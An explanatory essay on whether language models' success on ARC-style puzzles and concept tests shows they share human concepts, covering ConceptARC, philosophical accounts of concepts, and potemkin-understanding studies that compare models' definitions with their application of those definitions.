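# What Performance on Human-Designed Tasks Shows About Whether Language Models Share Human Concepts

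## What it would mean for a model to share a human concept

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of the tests researchers give them are taken from or based on studies of human thinking, such as analogies, stories about people who hold false beliefs, moral dilemmas and grid puzzles. When a person does well on such a test, researchers usually conclude that the person has the concepts it draws on. Models now match or beat people on many of these tests, but researchers disagree about whether to draw the same conclusion about models. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "having the same concept" means, since the phrase can refer to several quite different things.

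A concept is, roughly, a way of grouping cases (such as being inside, a false belief, or a haiku) that a thinker can apply to new cases and use in several kinds of task. The puzzle below is based on the concept of being inside. It is an invented example in the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), one of the best-known tests of abstract reasoning in AI. The digits stand for colours, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

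```
Input                 Output
2 0 0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0 0         0 1 1 1 1 0 0
0 1 2 0 1 0 2         0 1 2 0 1 0 0
0 1 0 0 1 0 0         0 1 0 0 1 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0 0         0 1 1 1 1 0 0
0 0 0 2 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

A solver receives two or three such pairs, each with a box of a different size in a different place, and then one more input without its output. The solver has to produce the missing output without being told the rule. Most people would quickly work out that the red cells inside the box stay and the red cells outside it disappear.

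### ARC and ConceptARC

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He designed 1,000 puzzles, called "tasks", by hand, with 400 for training and 600 for evaluation. He kept 200 of the evaluation tasks private so that no developer could prepare for them. Each task has a few demonstration pairs of input and output grids (3.3 pairs on average) and usually one test input. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 and use up to ten colours. The solver has to construct the whole output grid, including its height and width, and gets credit only if every cell is right. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input to make up for slips and slightly ambiguous tasks. People work with coloured squares on a screen. Models usually receive the same grids as arrays of digits, as Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction at the Santa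 Fe Institute, explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

Chollet wanted a test that people could pass without schooling or practice. He therefore tried to restrict the tasks to what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her collaborators call core knowledge, a small stock of notions that people have from birth or acquire very early. His list covers objects that hold together and persist, small numbers and counting, and elementary geometry, including containment (being inside or outside a perimeter). He also listed goal-directedness, though he allowed that solvers might not need it. The tasks contain no language and no pictures of real things. Mitchell points out that whether core knowledge is innate is controversial, and Chollet conceded that he might not have captured it correctly.

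The restriction follows from how he defines intelligence, as the efficiency with which a learner turns what it starts with and what it has experienced into new skills. In schematic form, each task contributes to a system's intelligence the expected value of

skill × generalisation ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information it gains during training. Generalisation here means how much of the solution the training leaves open. A score measures only the skill term, so under this definition two systems with the same score can differ enormously, because one may have needed a million practice puzzles to reach it.

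Chollet also conjectured that a program able to solve ARC at a human level would readily understand human demonstrations and behave as people expect, because it would start from the same core knowledge as people. He called this highly speculative and said it might be entirely wrong, especially if ARC turned out to be solvable by unintelligent shortcuts.

Solving one task is weak evidence that a model has any particular concept. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, illustrated this with an ARC task that a person would solve by counting shapes and comparing the totals. A program that solves it may have used some other strategy that happens to work on that instance, so its success doesn't establish that it has a general grasp of "counting" or "greater than". The researchers therefore chose 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "same and different" and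 "count", and wrote ten new tasks by hand for each. Each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480.

The tasks within a group differ considerably. In one sameness task, the solver must keep only objects of the same shape, and in another, only lines with the same orientation. In a third, a grey line splits the grid in two, and the solver must copy both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they are not. Moskvichev and colleagues argued that a solver that handles most of the tasks in such a group probably has a rich understanding of the concept.

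The 415 people recruited online to solve the puzzles averaged between 83% and 97% accuracy, depending on the concept. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored no higher than 33% on any of the 16 concepts. On "inside and outside", people scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 10%. GPT-4 did too poorly for there to be much debate about whether its success showed that it shared human concepts.

### The scores at the end of 2026

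There is success now. ARC has become ARC-AGI-1, the first in a series, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format. The foundation that runs them keeps a public table, ARC Prize's *Results*, whose November 2026 entries include these:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% |
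| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% |

For comparison, the best program in the first public ARC competition, in 2020, solved 21% of the hidden tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen faster. In the 2025 competition, which tightly limited entrants' computing power, the best score was 24%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the 2026 competition, the best score was 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% mark required for the grand prize. Both 2026 figures come from the winning team's own press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (4 December 2026). A third version, covered in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, replaces the static grids with interactive environments.

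These scores are hard to compare with human ones. Only two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the organisers checked that at least two of them could solve it. This shows that people can solve the tasks without training, but it doesn't give an average person's score, so we can't tell from it whether 95.8% is above or below "human level". Still, failure on the puzzles is no longer a reason to dismiss the question of whether models share human concepts.

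### Three things that sharing could mean

Suppose a model solves the box puzzle and a hundred more of the same type, keeping the red cells that a person would keep and deleting the ones that a person would delete. The model then shares the concept of being inside in the weakest sense, because it gives the same answers as people on the cases tested. We can call this sense *same verdicts*.

The model could have produced the right output without using anything like containment. For example, the rule "keep a red cell if there is a blue cell somewhere to its left, to its right, above it and below it" gives exactly the right output on any grid with a single rectangular box. But if a grid has four separate boxes, one on each side of a red cell, that cell has blue in all four directions without being inside any box. A model using this rule would keep the cell, whereas a person would delete it. Mitchell's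 group has found real cases of models producing correct grids while outputting rules that the designers never intended.

In a stronger sense, *same use*, a model shares a concept if it keeps agreeing with people on cases nobody has tested yet and in other kinds of tasks. For example, a model that shares the concept of being inside can explain it, sort new pictures by it, draw a box that contains exactly two of five dots, and repair a solution in which one cell was wrongly kept. The model should agree with people about as much as they agree with each other, which is not perfectly. They may disagree, for instance, about whether a cell is inside a box that has a gap in one wall.

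For years, there have been programs that solve a benchmark's tasks but do poorly on new tasks involving the same concepts. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell took the program that came second in the 2020 ARC competition and picked out tasks it had solved. One required moving all objects to a red boundary. They then wrote 12 variations on the idea of a boundary, and the program solved one. It had also solved a task that asked for the colour of the topmost stripe, but it solved only four of 14 variations on "top and bottom". Odouard and Mitchell offered these small samples to illustrate their method. They had more data on two neural networks trained on RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on a classic IQ test. One network answered 89% of ordinary test problems correctly but only 62% of 210 new problems about sameness,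 a relation included in its training. The other fell from 73% to 49%.

A third sense, *same organisation*, concerns what happens inside the model. A representation is the pattern of activity in a model that stands for an input or a task. In this sense, a model shares the concept of being inside if its representations group cases as the human concept does and it uses those representations to produce its answers. A model might pass every existing test of use for "inside" with one procedure for rectangles, an unrelated one for round outlines, and a store of word associations for sentences about coins in cups. Its answers would agree with people's, but nothing inside it would group these cases together. Another model might use a common pattern whenever one thing encloses another, in grids and sentences alike, so that its answers change when a researcher alters that pattern. Only the second model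 has the human organisation, though it need not work through the puzzle in the same steps as a brain.

### What philosophers count as having a concept

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to have a concept, and their main accounts fit these senses only in part.

On one account, having a concept means having an ability. Someone has the concept of a barrier if they can recognise barriers, reason about them and extend the idea to new material. Odouard and Mitchell take this view, arguing that understanding a concept requires the ability to use it in varied contexts. They give the example of what chain-link fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs have in common. They cite the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who defines a concept as "a competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category". If this account is right, sharing a concept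 is just using it in the same way, and a broad enough set of tests could in principle show whether a model shares a human concept.

Other philosophers, most famously Jerry Fodor, hold that a concept is an inner representation that takes part in thinking and explains why the thinker has those abilities. On this view, sharing a concept requires having the same inner organisation. A thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981 lends support to this view. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. Its behaviour would be as good as a person's for as long as the list lasted, but most readers feel that it would understand nothing. A defender of the ability account can answer that no such list could physically exist, so any real system with equally broad abilities must have found some economical way of organising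 the cases. That seems right to a point, but it treats broad ability only as evidence of a certain inner organisation, and an economical organisation need not be the one humans use.

On another account, concepts are partly social. In 1979, Tyler Burge described a patient who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. But his belief is still about arthritis, because he uses the word as a member of a community and would accept a doctor's correction. He has the concept by deference, although his grasp of it is faulty. Patrick Butlin applied this idea to AI in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*. He argued that a pure language model such as GPT-3 could not understand talk about concrete things, because it performed only linguistic tasks and so did not represent anything beyond language. In his view, a chatbot that performs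 tasks concerning the world outside language is a better candidate, and it could acquire human concepts through language, as people acquire many of theirs, without perceiving the things they refer to.

Deference weakens the link between having a concept and scoring well on tests. Burge's patient would fail a quiz on arthritis but still has the concept. If models can have concepts in this way, a wrong answer is only weak evidence that a model lacks the concept, and a right answer isn't what gives it the concept. This applies less to "inside", because ordinary speakers don't defer to specialists about what being inside means. For many practical purposes, people also care about how a concept is used rather than whether someone has it by deference. A hospital that employed Burge's patient to diagnose arthritis, for example, would care about how he used the concept.

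Much of this research is meant to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment proposals rely on models already having human concepts, including moral ones such as harm or honesty, so that developers only have to direct a model towards a concept rather than build it from examples. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives one reason to think models might have these concepts. It states that the world lends itself to certain summaries (such as the temperature of a gas in place of the position of every molecule), and that a wide variety of learning systems, human and artificial, will arrive at roughly the same ones. These proposals require more than a model that gives the same verdicts as people. A model that agreed with people about harm in every tested case, but did so by the moral equivalent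 of the four-direction rule, would disagree with them in some situation that nobody had thought to test.

### Performance, competence and training

Psychologists distinguish performance, the observed score, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell illustrates the difference with Jean Piaget's observation that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy once a cloth covers it. Piaget concluded that they do not know that hidden objects continue to exist. Many later psychologists think that the babies do know, but may forget about the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements a search requires. On that view, the babies perform poorly for reasons that have little to do with their competence.

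A system can also perform well without having the concept. A system that follows the four-direction rule can solve every single-box puzzle without any competence with containment. The same benchmark can therefore give one system a score that is too low as a measure of the concept and another a score that is too high.

For models, the training before the test also matters. Pretraining is a model's initial, general training on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen task or dataset, such as thousands of ARC-style puzzles with their solutions. If a model passes after pretraining alone, the question is whether it learned the concept during pretraining. If it passes only after fine-tuning on similar puzzles, another question is whether fine-tuning brought out a concept the model already had, taught it the concept, or taught it a rule that works well on puzzles of that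 type. Chollet had this in mind when he wrote that a good benchmark should not let developers "buy" performance with unlimited training data.

### The inference as a ratio

For same verdicts no inference is needed. Passing the test is the whole of what the phrase means. For the two stronger senses a pass is evidence, and the rules of probability give a simple way to express how strong it is. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A if B is true. Then

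posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | concept shared) / P(pass | concept not shared)

The prior odds are the odds, judged before the test, that the model shares the concept. The posterior odds are what those odds should become if the model passes. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a model with the concept would pass, divided by the chance that a model without it would pass.

How strongly a pass suggests that a model has a concept depends on how likely a model without the concept would be to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the concept would pass with probability 0.9. If a model without it would pass with probability 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a pass multiplies the odds by nine. Someone who began at even odds should now be 90% confident. If a model without the concept would pass with probability 0.8, the ratio is only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the same person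 should move from 50% to about 53%.

The same calculation applies to failures. A failure multiplies the odds that the model has the concept by 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, in the first case and by 0.1 / 0.2, or one half, in the second. Failing a test can therefore be evidence against a concept even when passing it is little evidence for one. This holds only if models that have the concept usually pass. If the test also requires something unrelated that makes such models fail, as having to search for the toy may have made Piaget's infants fail, then a failure is weak evidence too.

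The ratio also explains why ConceptARC has groups of dissimilar tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model without the concept has some rule that solves any one task with probability 0.5, while a model with the concept solves it with probability 0.9. If ten tasks are so different that success on each is independent of the others, the chance of solving all ten is about 0.35 with the concept and about 0.001 without it, and the ratio is over 350. If the ten tasks are near copies, a rule that solves one solves them all, and the ratio stays at 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 however many copies are added. One grid with four boxes is much better for distinguishing containment from the four-direction rule than a hundred single-box puzzles, which barely help.

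A person who lacks a concept often has little chance of passing a test of it. Researchers can sometimes find a handful of questions, called a keystone set, that no person could answer correctly without understanding the concept. But a model's training data may have included the puzzle and its solution, thousands of puzzles of the same kind, or records of people's answers to them. The model may also have learned a rule that the designer overlooked. Each of these raises the probability of passing without the concept but doesn't change the probability of passing with it.

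## Why a test that works for people may not work for a model

No set of correct answers, however large, determines which rule produced it. If a concept either applies or doesn't apply to each of 20 poems, there are 2^20 ways to sort them into the two groups. Ten correct answers are consistent with 2^10 = 1,024 of those ways, only one of which also sorts the other ten poems correctly. If the number of poems is unlimited, so is the number of rules that fit the answers so far. Teachers can still find out whether pupils know what a haiku is, usually with a few questions, because they know how pupils tend to go wrong, but models may go wrong in other ways.

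### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue, because a grue emerald first examined after t would have been blue all along. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and is therefore also grue. These emeralds fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". The two generalisations differ only about emeralds that nobody will have examined before t.

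Goodman pointed out that whether green is a simpler idea than grue depends on which terms one starts with. If one starts with green and blue, only grue's definition has to mention a time. But suppose people grew up with grue and "bleen", where a thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or nobody does and it is green. They would have to define green as "grue if someone examines it before t, and otherwise bleen", and would find green the odd one. Goodman's own explanation for why people prefer green was that they rely on the terms they have long used for making predictions. Whether or not that justifies the preference, it seems right as a description. People start with much the same groupings and try those first, so a teacher rarely has to worry that a pupil has learned grue instead of green.

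Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein gives an example from arithmetic, which Verheggen restates in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, you should now answer 5. Your past sums can't refute the sceptic, because plus and quus agree on all of them. As Kripke writes in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". Nor can you refute the sceptic by saying that you are following the same rule as before, since the dispute is about which rule that was.

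Kripke wanted to know what fact about you could make it true that you meant plus, whereas a tester assumes that there is such a fact and tries to discover it. But one answer he considered, the dispositional view, is relevant to testing. It says that you meant plus because you would have given the sum if someone had asked about other numbers. This is close to *same use*, which also depends on untested cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists systematic errors among the problems for this view. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong sums, but we would normally say that she means addition and makes mistakes, not that she is flawlessly computing some other function. A tester therefore can't tell just by counting wrong answers whether they come from a different rule or from slips in applying the right one.

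ARC puzzles raise this problem in practice because they give a solver only two or three examples of a rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a task whose demonstrations are all 3 by 3 grids. Each row contains one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Two research groups have written programs that produce new instances of the task. One program keeps to 3 by 3 grids. The other produces wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to the region that contains the odd cell. Both fit the demonstrations, but a solver would have little reason to guess the second version of the rule. Programs that models wrote to capture the rules of ARC tasks scored only about 3% on the second group's broader instances, and people would probably have done badly too. A fair test of whether a model extends a rule as people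 do has to use only cases on which people would agree.

### Keystone sets and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, which follow patterns. A pupil who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single example exposes the mistake. Exam writers know the usual mistakes and can include a question for each. Even for people, a score is limited evidence of understanding, because exams favour those who are good at exams, as MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* points out.

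Mancoridis and colleagues turn the argument into a formal framework. Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible examples and possible definitions. An interpretation is a function `f` that assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. There is one correct interpretation, `f*`. The set `F_h` contains every interpretation that a human might have, and `F_l` contains every interpretation that a language model might have. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

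```
if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*
```

A person who is right about everything in S must be right about the whole concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it is right about everything in S but its interpretation still differs from `f*`. Each string it gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the villages of painted façades in the Russian legend.

The table below gives an invented example about haiku, which the study defines simply as three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. The example assumes that people can misunderstand the concept in only three ways. The first column has a sentence that states the correct definition, and the others have poems. "Yes" means that someone with that interpretation would accept the sentence or poem.

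| Interpretation | Correct definition | Rain, 5-7-5 | Parking ticket, 6-5-6 | Rain, 4-6-4 | Parking ticket, 5-7-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Human: lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | no | no | no | no | no |
| Human: any three short lines | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Human: any three lines with 17 syllables in total | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Non-human: the textbook definition, plus any poem worded like a famous haiku | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

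The definition is a keystone set on its own, because a person with any of the three human misreadings would reject it. A teacher who preferred examples could use the first two poems. The 5-7-5 poem about rain rules out the first misreading, and the 6-5-6 poem about a parking ticket rules out the other two. A model with the non-human interpretation passes either test. It then produces two potemkins, accepting a 4-6-4 poem as a haiku because the poem mentions rain on a pond and rejecting a valid haiku about a parking ticket.

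The main theoretical result is that keystone sets are valid tests for models if `F_l = F_h`, that is, if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways that people can. This condition is stricter than necessary. A model could misunderstand haiku in ways no person ever has, and the test would still be valid if each of those misunderstandings led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. However, nobody has a list of them. Teachers have catalogued pupils' mistakes for generations, but models are new, and their behavior changes from one release to the next.

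There is reason to expect some overlap between the two sets, because models learn from text that contains people's explanations and confusions. But a model learns by predicting text, and any rule that predicts well is good enough for that. A definition is therefore an especially doubtful keystone. People usually find it harder to state an exact definition than to recognise an example, so someone who can state one has probably understood the concept. A model has been trained on thousands of nearly identical definitions of a haiku, so the definition may be the easiest thing about haiku for it to produce.

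Testing a model on a random sample of questions doesn't solve the problem either. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But to conclude from that score that the model can write a haiku or spot a bad one, we must also assume that it has no potemkins.

### How often models misapply what they can define

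Mancoridis and colleagues tested this on seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined each concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. They then gave each model three kinds of task, using only the concepts it had defined correctly.

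In the classification task, the model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. The examples for psychological biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. In the generation task, the model had to produce an instance under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

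The researchers call the share of wrong answers after a correct definition the potemkin rate. It averaged 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. Guessing on yes-or-no questions produces 50% errors, so the researchers doubled that rate to make 1 correspond to chance. They didn't double the other two because guessing is very unlikely to produce, for example, a correct sonnet. The 0.55 therefore represents errors on about 27.5% of classification answers, compared with 40% for generation and editing. The researchers also doubled two other measures in the table for the same reason.

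| Measure | Reported value | Doubled? | Share of answers wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | yes | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | yes | 11% |
| Automated lower bound | 0.62 | yes | 31% |

The incoherence test was meant to distinguish between two explanations of the errors. A model might have a stable concept that differs slightly from the human one, or it might have no stable concept. The researchers asked each of nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of every concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each of its examples was an instance. A model with a stable but unusual concept should classify the examples the same way it did when writing them. GPT-4o failed to do so in 32% of cases. In the paper's opening illustration, it explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly,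 supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better on this test. OpenAI's o3-mini gave conflicting answers in only about 1.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 still got about 24% of the classifications, 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the edits wrong. This combination could mean that the model had a stable interpretation that differed from the human one, or that its own examples were textbook cases, which are easy to classify, and the researchers' examples were harder.

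The automated procedure uses no human graders. When a model correctly answered a question from a standard exam-style benchmark, the researchers had it write five more questions on the same concept. The model answered each one, wrote a second version of the answer with a subtle error, and later graded both versions. A grade that differed from the expected one counted as a potemkin. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it.

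Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound. When the model's answer and its grade conflict, one of them is mistaken, but the procedure misses wrong answers that the model approves. However, the rate is a lower bound on all mistakes, including some that don't come from misunderstanding the concept. For example, if a model is supposed to introduce a subtle error but produces a correct answer instead, it will later approve that answer, and the procedure will count this as a failure to understand family relations.

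The same problem affects the framework as a whole. A poet may understand haiku perfectly but count "fire" as two syllables where the examiner counts one. If an interpretation is a function from strings to verdicts, that poet's interpretation is not `f*`. Such slips vary endlessly, so if `F_h` included them, no small keystone set could exist, even for people. The framework works only if we ignore people's slips and count only their misconceptions, but the experiments count every wrong answer by a model as a potemkin.

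A person who understands a concept could still easily fail some of the generation tasks at the first attempt. One game-theory prompt, for example, asked for a 3 by 3 table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where no player could do better without another doing worse). Two models failed every game-theory generation task on concepts they had defined correctly. On psychological biases, where the task was to write a passage showing two named biases and avoiding a third, Claude 3.5 made no errors.

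The study had no human control group, which would have shown how much of the error rate is slips. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, and for the rhyming case that is easy to believe. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the lack of a control group and adds that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. That seems clearly true, so a definition isn't a strict keystone even for people. The post also objects that the doubling inflates the results, but it halves all three columns, including the two that the researchers hadn't doubled. So it gives error rates of 20% for generation and editing, when they were 40%. Its author guesses that people's rate would be lower than 20 to 30%, and thinks the results are some evidence that models generalise badly.

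Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether a more demanding keystone would help, since reciting the quadratic formula might not be enough to show that a student understands it. In a simulation, they required a correct definition plus several correct classifications, and performance on ten further classification questions improved only modestly.

All the models in the study are now out of date, and there seems to be no published rerun on newer ones. Related work from 2026 suggests that the gap between stating something and applying it persists on some tests but is small on others. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character in a story knows with questions that require using that knowledge, such as predicting what the character will do. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, a Llama model answered 99.4% of the first kind correctly and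 27.5% of the second. On another, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. Prompts and other interventions closed part of the gap, which suggests that the models sometimes failed to use information they had.

The 94.2% may also overstate how well models know definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports on models that had to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had falsified. One term refers to a backup element that takes over after a failure in a primary element. The falsified version left out "in a primary element", and a reasoning model filled in the missing phrase and accepted the definition. In 78 cases, both reasoning models in the study accepted a falsified definition that at least one other model had rejected. A model that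 can produce a correct definition may still fail to notice a wrong one, though a person who knew the term well might also read past the omission.

### Five uses of one ARC rule

A familiar concept such as haiku comes with a definition that a model has read many times. The rule of a new ARC puzzle doesn't. PotARCin, whose name combines "potemkin" and "ARC", applies the potemkin idea to such rules. Beger and colleagues show a model the demonstrations for an ARC task and test five uses of the rule. For the puzzle in which red cells outside a blue box disappear, they would be these:

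- Definition: write a Python program that deletes the red cells outside the box, for any grid of this type.
- Classification: look at five new pairs of grids and decide which of them follow the rule. All five verdicts must be right.
- Generation: invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair in which, for example, one red cell outside the box has survived.
- Inversion: given an output grid, find an input that would produce it.

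For each task, one program generates fresh instances and another checks the answers by computing the correct output for any input. The tests used the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new handmade tasks called P-ARC. The researchers ran everything twice. The table gives percentages, and "All five" is the share of tasks on which a model passed every use.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1: output grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five | ARC-AGI-1: all five if independent | P-ARC: output grid | P-ARC: all five |
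|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

The three leading proprietary models produce the right grid for 84–89% of the familiar tasks, but the five models pass all five uses on only 21–58% of them. No model passes all five uses on more than 8% of the new tasks. The models also rank differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 has the lowest score on output grids, yet it passes all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5 and about as often as Claude.

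Part of this drop occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one. Gemini's scores on the five uses were 79.2%, 75.9%, 88.0%, 85.8% and 88.2%. If success on one use were unrelated to success on the others, it would pass all five on 0.792 × 0.759 × 0.880 × 0.858 × 0.882 = 40.0% of tasks, the independence baseline in the table. If its failures overlapped as much as possible, it would pass all five on 75.9% of tasks, its score on its weakest use. The actual figure, 58.2%, is about halfway between the two. Every model scored above its independence baseline on both sets of tasks.

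Beger and colleagues point out that differences in difficulty between tasks would produce this pattern even if the models had no single grasp of each rule to bring to all five uses. A model that used five unrelated methods would still tend to pass all five uses on easy tasks and fail several on hard ones.

The new tasks also reverse the 2025 finding that models could define concepts they couldn't apply. On P-ARC, where models define a concept by writing a program, every model does worst on definition, scoring 6–25%. Claude finds the right output grid for 64% of the tasks but writes a correct program for only 25%. Definition is also the strictest test, since a program has to work on many instances, while a grid answers only one. But the reversal is what we would expect if models did well on definitions in 2025 partly because the definitions were in their training text.

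### Misunderstanding or unreliability

A model can fail one of five uses of a rule because its grasp of the rule doesn't extend to that use, or because it is somewhat unreliable at everything. Beger and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by taking 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses and giving it five more tests per trial. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when the tests covered all five uses, and in 20.2% when they repeated a single use. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small, and when the researchers left out the generation task, it shrank to 15.0% against 14.4%.

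So on these tasks, asking the same kind of question again exposed failures about four fifths as often as varying the question did. This suggests that unreliability was the main cause. But the choice of tasks favours this result, because the 20 tasks included only those where GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses. If it had a rule that it could apply to grids but could never invert, that task would have been excluded, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how common such cases are.

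The models were also unreliable in other results. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the next, but only 146 tasks were in both groups. When it was given ten new versions of the tests for each of the 20 selected tasks, it failed at least one version for 15 of them. Its programs never failed, even on up to 10,000 additional grids. A computer runs the program exactly, but the model has to carry out the rule itself in the other four uses. On these tasks, GPT-5.4 seems to have found the right rule but sometimes made mistakes in applying it.

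Beger and colleagues tested consistency on tasks for which a model had written a correct program (one that handled the demonstrations and the test example). They compared the program's output with the model's own answers in classification, generation and inversion. The model's correct answers were consistent with the program 99.1% of the time, but its wrong answers only 21.1% of the time. The researchers take this as direct evidence of a "Potemkin-like failure mode".

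Much of the contrast is built into the comparison, because a program that always gives the right verdict must disagree with every wrong answer. A program could agree with a wrong answer only if it was also wrong about that grid, which would have to be outside the handful used to certify the program as correct. Perfect programs would have brought the figure down to 0% without making the models any less coherent. The figure does rule out that most of the errors came from a faulty rule that the model had also written into its program.

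The counts behind the figure are more informative because they show how often a model made an error after writing a correct program. The rates below are pooled over the five models.

| Errors after a correct program | ARC-AGI-1 | P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (single verdicts) | 7% | 19% |
| Generation | 16% | 40% |
| Inversion | 10% | 30% |

These rates are the study's closest equivalent to the 2025 potemkin rates, which in raw terms were 27.5% for classification and 40% for generation. They are much lower on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the generation rate is about as high as in 2025, though the P-ARC rates for generation and inversion are based on only 128 cases each. The concepts and models differ too much for the comparison to show a trend.

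It is hard to say how people would compare. The researchers kept a P-ARC task only if at least one colleague other than its author could produce the correct output grid. This feasibility check doesn't measure how often people would pass all five uses. Most people couldn't write the Python program, although they could explain the rule in words. People also make mistakes on these puzzles. An earlier study recorded wrong outputs from human solvers for 374 of the 400 training tasks, with an average of more than eight per task.

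The models also had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations each time they used it, because each use began in a new session. A person would normally work it out once and remember it. When a model classifies correctly and then edits incorrectly, it may have inferred a different rule the second time. That would be a difference from people, but it concerns the model's reliability in finding a rule more than its ability to use one.

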